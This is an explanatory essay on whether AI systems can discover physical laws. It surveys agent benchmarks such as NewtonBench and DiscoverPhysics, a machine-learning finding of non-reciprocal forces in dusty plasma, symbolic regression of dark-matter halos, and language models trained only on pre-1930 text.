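The timing of observations matters a great deal. In one simulation, the stars follow a very elongated orbit and spend only 0.2% of their time near their closest approach. A hundred evenly spaced observations gave an estimate of the closest distance that was about 70% off. An expert who looked broadly first and then concentrated on the promising stretches got within 2% using 50 observations.

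The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 49.4% of the questions correctly when limited to 100 observations and 73.9% when given the whole table. Under the limit, it used only 33 observations on average. Koblischke and colleagues found that the agents tended to stop as soon as they had a plausible answer. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took finer and finer readings of a star's speed, but around the wrong moments. Its estimates rose because the measurements were getting more precise, but it apparently concluded that the star was moving faster there. Its result was 45% off. In another run on the same task, it kept track of when the star had been fastest and came within 2%.

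Some simulations have altered gravity, with a force proportional to 1/r^(2+α), and the agent has to find α, which is zero in Newton's law. If α is 0.03 and the orbit is nearly circular, Newton's formula for rotating orbits gives 365.5° between one farthest point and the next instead of 360°, so a few well-timed observations can reveal a small change in the exponent. With the whole table, o4-mini solved all the altered-gravity tasks in several runs, but it couldn't do so consistently when its observations were limited. The agent knows from the question that the force is a power of the distance, so it only has to find one number.

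Real observations also vary in quality and price, and *MaD Physics* (2026) adds this trade-off to a similar test in three areas of physics.

### Laws that aren't in the textbooks

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent more control. In the gravitation tasks, the agent sets two masses and a distance, and a simulator returns the force. The hidden law differs from Newton's (for example, the force might fall off as 1/r^1.5), so an agent that recites the textbook formula is wrong.

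The benchmark has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. The altered laws come in three levels of difficulty and three settings. In the simplest setting, the agent sees the law's output directly. In the other two, the law operates inside a larger simulated system, and the agent has to infer the law from the system's behavior. An answer is correct if it has the same form as the hidden law, even if the constants differ.

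OpenAI's GPT-5 found 72.9% of the laws overall, but only 29.9% of the hardest laws in the most complex systems. Eleven models averaged 66% accuracy on gravitation when the agents could observe the force, 47% in simple systems, and 32% in complex ones.

Zheng and colleagues also added random errors to the measurements for a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. Even the lowest noise level, 0.0001, reduced its accuracy by 13–15%, and accuracy kept falling as the noise increased. But its formulas still predicted values about as well as before. Noise makes it harder to tell apart formulas that predict almost the same values, so an agent can predict well with the wrong one.

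Being able to run code helped the weaker models and slightly hurt the stronger ones. The researchers suspect that the stronger models used it to refine the first formula that fitted reasonably well, instead of trying other forms.

In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three newer but fairly small models on the same benchmark. They compared a plain agent with one that keeps a record of its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each, considers four candidates whenever it proposes a new hypothesis, and checks its answer against the record before submitting it.

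| Model | Plain agent, all tasks | Plain agent, hardest tasks | With the record, all tasks | With the record, hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 3.7% | 60.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 7.4% | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 16.7% |

These scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do. In 15.7% of the plain agent's runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept it. With the record, this fell to 9.5%. Hosu blamed scientists for treating their models as fact and losing track of the data, and these agents did much the same within a single session.

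In September 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues gave some much stronger models a similar test in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* They took 118 problems from current research, altered a published formula for each, and built simulators whose random errors resemble those in the real data. One altered law adds a term for how the shaking from an earthquake fades with distance. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of the problems. On a score that gives half credit for finding only the published formula, GPT-6 got 72.5 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 got 58.7.

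To check how much the models relied on memory, the researchers also asked them to write down the published formulas without any data. The models recovered at least the published part of the altered law 92% of the time when all 14 could recall the original formula, and 61% of the time when none could. But they recovered the complete altered law in only 12–13% of cases, whether or not they knew the original. Memory therefore helped with the familiar part of a law but made little difference to the new part.

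Altering a law doesn't remove everything the models have learned from books. An agent experimenting in a world with altered gravity has already learned about forces, masses and powers of the distance, which is much more than Newton inherited. These tests therefore show more about whether a model can find an unfamiliar formula than about whether it could have made Newton's discovery.

### Do the choices help?

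An agent could do well because it chooses good experiments or because it analyses any data well. To tell which, some researchers have compared the experiments agents choose with randomly chosen ones.

In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) had a conventional program choose most of the measurements. The program first varies one input at a time around a middle value. A language model then proposes up to five laws, and the program searches 2,048 possible settings for those where the proposals disagree most, which is the strategy in the table of distances above. On medium-difficulty NewtonBench tasks with GPT-4.1, an agent that could run code used 43 measurements when it chose them itself, while the program used about 9. The program also recovered slightly more of the laws, 43% against 37.5%.

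But choosing the later measurements at random worked about as well. With GPT-4.1, random choice recovered 11 of 24 laws, and the two ways of measuring disagreement recovered 10 each. This isn't very surprising, because the data had no noise and the program fitted a power law to the logarithms of the first few measurements. Four well-chosen rows were enough for the table of lead balls, and any more would mostly be a check. The program was also limited to four measurements per request, which accounts for some of the savings.

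Choosing experiments seems to matter more in worlds with stranger physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds with features such as forces that periodically reverse, extra dimensions or invisible particles. The agent places test particles, sets their starting speeds and charges, and observes how they move. To pass, it must predict the paths of new particles and correctly explain the world's physics. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt and half with five. It did better with experiments it chose than with random ones, and it improved as it ran more experiments. Open-source models did about equally well with chosen and random experiments.

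Choosing experiments can also help with noise. In one world with 26 particles, Opus 4.7 still gave good explanations when the random errors were half as large as the variation in the particles' paths. According to its logs, it noticed the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect. In a world with only two particles, its explanations were poor once the noise passed 20%.

The strongest models failed most often in worlds with something hidden, such as invisible particles or a third species. In one failure, the agent didn't measure at enough different times to notice that the force changed over time. It could have requested those measurements, but it had no reason to suspect that time mattered.

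### Outdoing experts at AI research

So far the best evidence that a model can choose experiments well comes from AI research rather than physics. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight tasks from that field, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one specialised processor. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the model was judged against the best expert attempt.

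Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty range is wide, at 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the expert level. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much.

The experts typically changed one thing per experiment, like an experimenter who doubles one mass and leaves everything else alone. The best of them first measured how much results varied when nothing changed, so they could ignore improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and rarely repeated a run to check it.

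The goal of each task was a high score rather than a law, and each came with a problem, a measure of progress and a budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the measure of progress on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. They also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by novelty. None of these contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. TasteVal shows that a model can be better than experts at deciding what to try next towards a given goal. Newton did more than that, but it is the ability that Hosu said was missing.

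### Designing the instrument

All these systems work with equipment that somebody else chose. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari let a system choose the equipment too in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. Detectors send laser light down two long arms and back, and a passing wave shows up as a slight difference in length between the two paths.

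Their program, Urania, starts with a large grid of possible components, such as lasers and mirrors, each with adjustable settings. It simulates how much noise the arrangement would produce and changes the settings step by step to reduce it. It repeats this from many starting points and simplifies the best results. Some designs would be much more sensitive than the best human ones under the same practical limits, and would increase the volume of space in which a detector could observe events by up to 50 times. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so a 50-fold increase means seeing about 3.7 times as far. The designs exist only in simulation, and the physicists don't yet understand why some of them work.

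A program like this might have helped Cavendish, whose hardest problem was building an instrument sensitive enough to detect the pull of a lead ball. But it calculates the noise from known physics, so it can't discover that the physics is wrong. At most, it could design an instrument that someone else could use to discover the error.

### What people still decide

| System | Apparatus | What the machine can adjust | Measure of success |
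|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | A laboratory robot, a store of yeast strains | The strain and the added chemicals | Whether growth differs as predicted |
| Gravity-Bench | Two simulated stars | The times of observation | Closeness to a known answer |
| NewtonBench (gravitation) | A simulator of an altered law | Two masses and a distance | Same form as the hidden law |
| DiscoverPhysics | A simulator of moving particles | Starting positions, speeds, charges, times | Predicted paths and an explanation |
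| TasteVal | One processor and a coding agent | Almost anything one can describe and program | Score on hidden test data |
| Urania | A simulated grid of optical components | The layout and settings of the detector | Sensitivity to chosen signals |

A learner that chooses its own experiments controls the conditions, one of the three things that the maker of a dataset can fix. People then have one less way to build a hypothesis into the data, because nobody has decided in advance that the masses should vary while the temperature stays the same.

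People still mostly choose which quantities the learner can vary. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes NewtonBench as a setting where the learner already knows the relevant variables. An agent there can't test what would happen if one of the balls had an electric charge, because the simulator has no such setting. Nobody had given Ørsted a list of things to vary, so he could put glass, wood and stone between a wire and a compass needle.

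Whether this amounts to encoding the hypothesis depends on the system. In Gravity-Bench's altered-gravity task it nearly does, since people supply everything except one number. In NewtonBench people supply the idea that force depends on masses and distance, but the agent must find out how. In DiscoverPhysics nothing in the controls refers to invisible particles, so an agent that infers one has added something of its own, as Le Verrier and Adams did when they inferred Neptune. Agents fail most in the worlds with these particles, but success there would also be the hardest to credit to the designers.

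The measure of success helps the learner in a different way, by defining which problem to work on without containing the law. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores programs on how well they forecast the results of new experiments. This suits law discovery better than comparing formulas because nobody needs to know the right formula, though someone still has to decide which experiments to forecast.

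In 1680, a learner that could choose its own experiments could not have measured the pull between two lead balls, because no instrument was sensitive enough. It could have requested Newton's experiment with pendulums of gold and wood, but only if it considered the possibility that weight was not proportional to mass, or tested every available material by default.

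## Has machine learning found a law that nobody knew?

Nearly all the laws that programs recovered in earlier tests were already in textbooks, and researchers had made up the rest. To count as a discovery, a relation should be previously unknown, hold for data the model never saw, and give the right answers outside the conditions of its training data.

Newton's law meets this standard easily. Edmond Halley used it to predict that the comet of 1682 would return in 1758, and the comet did. Kepler's period law also meets the standard, because it holds for Uranus and Neptune, which were unknown in his day. Kepler had the wrong explanation for his law, so a program could pass without matching the *Principia*.

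### Unequal forces in a dusty plasma

The strongest candidate so far comes from a dusty plasma experiment at Emory University in Atlanta. A plasma is a gas in which some atoms have lost electrons, and a dusty plasma also contains small charged particles. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues floated 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, in an argon plasma above a metal plate. They described the experiment in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023), which the journal PNAS published in 2025.

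Each sphere picks up roughly 10,000 electrons, so the spheres repel one another. But positively charged atoms also stream down past them at more than two kilometres per second and bunch up below each one, like the wake behind a boat. This wake pulls a lower sphere towards the one above it, while the lower sphere still repels the upper one. The forces between the two are therefore unequal, or non-reciprocal. Newton's third law still holds once the forces on the plasma are included. Huygens had imagined something similar, with an unseen medium between Jupiter and the Sun.

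The researchers swept a sheet of laser light through the spheres 200 times per second while a camera took about 40 pictures per sweep, which gave each sphere's position in three dimensions. They assumed that a sphere's horizontal acceleration is the sum of three things, and trained a separate neural network for each:

- **Forces from other spheres.** The network takes the horizontal distance between two spheres, their heights and a label for the size of each.
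- **Forces from the surroundings.** The network takes the sphere's position and its size label.
- **Drag from the gas.** The network takes only the size label and returns a number, which the model multiplies by the sphere's velocity.

Nobody had measured the individual spheres, so the researchers used each one's average height as its size label, because heavier spheres float lower.

Calculating accelerations directly from the recorded positions was a problem because, at 200 positions per second, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre in one position causes an error of at least 40 mm/s² in the acceleration. The researchers instead multiplied each path by a smooth function and integrated over a short time, a step they found necessary. Integration by parts then let them differentiate the smooth function, which they knew exactly, instead of the noisy path.

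They divided each recording into ten consecutive stretches, trained on nine and predicted the accelerations in the tenth, and repeated this for every stretch. The average R² was between 0.991 and 0.996 in all five experiments.

An accurate total force could hide errors in the separate forces, so the researchers also calculated the spheres' masses in two ways. The first used drag, which depends on a sphere's width, and the width gives the mass. The second used the forces between spheres. Two spheres at the same height push each other equally hard, so the lighter one accelerates more, by a factor of 2.6 in one pair. The two sets of masses agreed well. The second method could give only ratios, since quartering every mass and halving every charge would leave the accelerations unchanged, so the researchers set the scale using the manufacturer's figure for the average mass. Astronomers face the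 same kind of ambiguity with G and the mass of the Sun.

### How much of this was new?

Some people had expected the unequal forces, according to Ilya Nemenman, one of the study's senior authors, quoted in Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025). According to Shu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*, other researchers had already measured the effect, and machine learning then showed how it depends on the distance between particles. When one sphere was 0.15 mm higher than a similar one close by, the force on the higher sphere was about twice the force on the lower one.

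The other findings concern two standard assumptions. One is about screening, the way a plasma partly hides a particle's charge. At a distance ρ, the usual formula for the force between two particles is proportional to

(1/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) e^(−ρ/λ)

where λ is the screening length. If λ is 0.4 mm, doubling the distance from 0.5 to 1 mm cuts the force to a ninth. If λ is 1.2 mm, the force falls only to about a fifth, which is closer to the quarter that an inverse-square law would give. Physicists commonly assume that λ depends only on the plasma, but in one experiment it was almost three times as long for a pair of large spheres as for a pair of small ones. This wasn't entirely new either, since Yu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which λ increased with particle size.

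The other assumption is that a particle's charge is proportional to its width, and so to the cube root of its mass. The exponent on mass should therefore be 1/3, but the experiments gave values from 0.30 to 0.80, rising with gas pressure. With an exponent of 0.80, doubling a sphere's width would make its charge about five times as large instead of doubling it. Collisions between the flowing charged atoms and gas atoms should push the exponent below 1/3, so they would not explain the higher values. To check that the method hadn't created the discrepancy, the researchers simulated spheres that obeyed the cube-root rule, and the model recovered their charges correctly.

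The charge result has the best claim to being something nobody knew. The model it came from held up on unseen data, but those data came from the same spheres at the same pressure as the training data. The five experiments covered only three pressures, from 0.75 to 1.2 pascals. The researchers have shown that an accepted rule fails, but not what should replace it. They have no formula for how the exponent changes with pressure, so they can't use the result to predict the charges at 5 pascals.

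### What the physicists supplied

People supplied much of this result. The physicists built in Newton's second law and the assumptions that forces add, that the horizontal force between two spheres acts along the line joining them, and that drag is proportional to speed. They chose the inputs so that none of the three networks could learn what another was meant to learn. Settling on this structure took more than a year of weekly meetings, according to Emory University. The physicists also chose the screening formula and the power law for the charge, and fitted both to the network's output.

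Leaving out Newton's third law was equally important. The graph network that rediscovered gravitation from the solar system had that law built in, so it could not have represented these unequal forces. The Emory physicists left it out because they knew that forces in a plasma can be unequal. But they had the network learn from the data how the forces depend on distance, height and size. It is hard to see how else they could have separated the effects of size and height, since heavier spheres always float lower.

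Shu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later used unequal forces to explain why small clusters of spheres stay orderly for tens of seconds and then suddenly fly apart. Their simulations came close to the observed rate only when they included the wakes. This result supports the unequal forces, but it doesn't test the findings about size, because the simulated spheres were nearly identical and the screening length was fixed.

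The study won the journal's Cozzarelli Prize (Emory University, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics*, 2026). Nemenman had titled his 2020 commentary on AI Feynman *AI theorist? Not yet*. In 2025 he still thought that AI systems had directly found very few fundamentally new things.

### A formula for dark matter

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar graph network to dark matter, which astronomers detect only through its gravity. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos. The goal was to use the masses, positions and speeds of nearby halos to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. The data were the 215,854 halos at the end of one computer simulation.

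They trained the network with a penalty that discouraged it from passing more numbers between halos than it needed, and it ended up passing only one. They then used Eureqa to find a formula for that number and another for how the network used it. The result can be written in two steps:

e = the sum over nearby halos of (C₄ + M′) / (C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇)

excess density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

Here M is the halo's own mass, M′ and r are a neighbour's mass and distance, and the C's are fitted constants. Heavier and closer neighbours therefore contribute more. The formula's average error was 0.088. The researchers also wrote a simpler formula by hand, based on an earlier idea, that adds up the masses within about 60 million light years. Its error was 0.121. Always predicting the same density gave an error of 0.421.

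The improvement is real, but the hand-made formula was a weak baseline, with three adjustable constants to the new formula's seven. Part of the result is also nearly true by definition, because the density around a halo is largely a measure of how much mass is nearby.

The formula does better outside its training conditions than the plasma study's result did. The researchers held back the fifth of halos in the densest surroundings, where matter is more than twice as dense as average. They repeated the whole procedure on the rest and got a formula of the same form. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the halos it had trained on to 0.142 on the dense ones, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

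But the halos came from a simulation, and its programmers had already written in the law of gravity, so the formula is at most a previously unknown consequence of a known law. It could still be important, since Kepler's laws are also consequences of Newton's, but it would need testing against real galaxies.

Cranmer and colleagues left the detailed interpretation to a future study. Later researchers took up the method more than the formula. *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) uses it to look for an equation that gives the proportion of matter in the universe from the positions and velocities of halos. The paper derives the equation from halos but also tests it on galaxies, which is a better check than holding back part of one simulation. In a later talk, *The Next Great Scientific Theory is Hiding Inside a Neural Network*, Miles Cranmer proposes a general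 version of the approach, in which researchers train large networks on data from many sciences and then translate what the networks have learned into formulas.

### Looking for what the old law leaves out

Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune by asking what force was missing from the explanation of Uranus's orbit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-Learning Non-Conservative Dynamics for New-Physics Detection*, automated part of this with a program called the Neural New-Physics Detector. It splits the force on a body between two networks. The first can represent only forces that conserve energy. The second is a universal approximator, but training charges a price, λ, for each unit of force it supplies. (This λ has nothing to do with the screening length.)

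Each unit of force left unexplained adds 1 to the training loss, and each unit supplied by the second network adds λ. The loss is therefore lowest when the second network supplies whatever force the first can't if λ is below 1, and when that force is left unexplained if λ is above 1. So as the researchers raise λ past 1, the prediction error stays near zero if every force conserves energy. If some force doesn't, the error jumps by the size of that force.

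The program was tested on three simulated systems: a double pendulum with friction, Uranus under the pull of Neptune, and two black holes losing energy to gravitational waves. The error jumped at λ = 1 in all three.

| Simulated system | Constant | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | Strength of friction | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Uranus | Neptune's mass, in Suns | 0.005 | 0.0052 |
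| Uranus | Neptune's distance | 3 | 3.004 |
| Black holes | Power of the speed in the drag force | 9 | 8.88 |

These tests were much easier than the historical problems. The simulated Neptune was about 100 times as heavy as the real one. The data covered more than five of Uranus's orbits, whereas astronomers in 1846 hadn't seen it complete one since its discovery in 1781. The program also received the exact acceleration at every point.

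The program also needed help to get formulas. When the researchers left the first network free, they could not extract any meaningful formula, so they gave it the form of the known forces. For the second network, they used the correct formula for the missing force and fitted only its constants. The program therefore detected that something was missing, but people supplied the formula for it.

The detector would also miss some discoveries. The correction that explains Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds conserves energy, and so does Asaph Hall's altered exponent. The first network could fit either one, so the error wouldn't jump. Poor data can also hide a missing force. If the records show an object moving in only one direction, constant friction looks the same as a constant pull like gravity. In the researchers' test of this case, the detector found nothing.

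### Smaller laws

Other candidates are relations within a particular science. According to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*, Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo identified a cause of cell division in 2017, working with the biophysicist Xavier Trepat. Their own equation-finding program had found the pattern, which they hadn't noticed. They didn't mention the program's role at first because Guimerà expected that no reviewer would accept an answer from an algorithm. If others have done the same, the published record understates how often programs find such patterns.

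In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) build formulas in stages instead of searching for the whole formula at once. Their program first finds simple combinations of variables that have a clear physical meaning, then combines those. It recovered Kepler's period law and then the law of gravitation. They also report improved versions of classical formulas for heat-driven turbulence, flow in pipes and lasers striking metal, and a new way to relate the aerodynamic forces on different aircraft. The aircraft result could be a useful law, because engineers want to apply such relations to aircraft they haven't tested.

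*Ranking Prompt–Plateau Correlations in Gamma-Ray Bursts with Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches data on gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, extremely bright flashes from distant galaxies. It checks whether the search recovers a relation that astronomers already use and whether any other simple relation predicts better. This comparison is good practice because a new formula that predicts no better than an old one adds little.

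*Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025) expects most new relations to come from complicated systems like these. It is doubtful about finding a new fundamental law comparable to general relativity, partly because physicists may already have many of the basic principles. That reason concerns how much is left to find more than what programs can do, so a program capable of finding Newton's law might still find nothing like it today.

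### Proofs start from premises

Language models have made real discoveries of a different kind. In 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they have also derived new results in theoretical physics. These discoveries don't settle whether a universal function approximator could discover Newton's law of gravitation.

A proof shows what follows from accepted premises. Given F = ma and an inverse-square pull, one can prove that a planet moves in an ellipse. The proof would be just as valid in a universe where gravity fell off as the cube of the distance, so we need observations to find out which universe we live in. A derivation in theoretical physics also starts from premises. Einstein needed general relativity before he could calculate the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's orbital precession that Newtonian gravity doesn't explain.

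Still, deduction was a large part of Newton's work. He used his theorem about rotating orbits to measure the exponent from a fact about the planets. Derman's challenge also requires a program to work out what a force law and a law of motion together imply, and the strongest language models can do that. The remaining task is to choose the premises from observations of the world.

### Models that have read only old books

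We can't test whether an ordinary language model could have come up with relativity, because its training text already covers it. In *AI Like It's 1930* (2025), Geoffrey Bilder proposed training a model only on text from before a cutoff date, such as 1930. Users would have to keep later facts, terms and ideas out of their questions, and would then see whether the model could help them recreate later breakthroughs.

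Michael Hla has built models of this kind. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, the first had 3.3 billion weights and trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hugging Face's *GPT-1905* describes another, trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. Its texts cover Max Planck's early work on radiation and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon, which Einstein introduced in 1905.

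This is a much better test of discovery than proving theorems. The experimental results that special relativity explains were already in print, but the model would have to propose new premises to account for them. There is no sign so far that either model has arrived at relativity or quantum mechanics unaided. But both are tiny by current standards, so their failure would be only weak evidence that larger models would fail too.

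The largest such model is talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The question-and-answer pairs that turned it into a chatbot also came from reference works of that period. The cutoff follows American copyright law, and the sources include scientific journals and patents (Boing Boing, 2026, *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930*).

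Talkie's cutoff is too late to test whether it could discover general relativity, because Einstein published the theory in 1915 and newspapers reported the eclipse results in 1919. The classic version of the thought experiment ends the training data in 1911, as abvx notes in *Talkie*. Researchers could instead test talkie on later discoveries, such as nuclear fission.

Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* describes three ways the team studied how far the model can go beyond the texts it was trained on. The first measures surprise, which is how improbable the model rates descriptions of later events. Researchers can calculate this because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The second tests the model on computer programming, which its texts never describe. The third compares it with a model of the same size trained on texts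 that include modern physics. If the modern model can't reason about relativity either, the old model's failure is weak evidence about discovery.

The team also found that later knowledge had leaked into the texts. For example, a scanned book from 1890 may have a preface from 1960, and a wrong catalogue date can let in a modern textbook. The results are hard to interpret because a model might succeed only because of these leaks or fail only because it is too small.

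Building such a model for Newton's law would be even harder. Far less text survives from before 1687 than from before 1905, and much of what Newton relied on, including Kepler's main works and Huygens's book on pendulums, was in Latin. The model would also have to work with the tables of planetary distances and periods, which contained most of the evidence, and not just the text about them.
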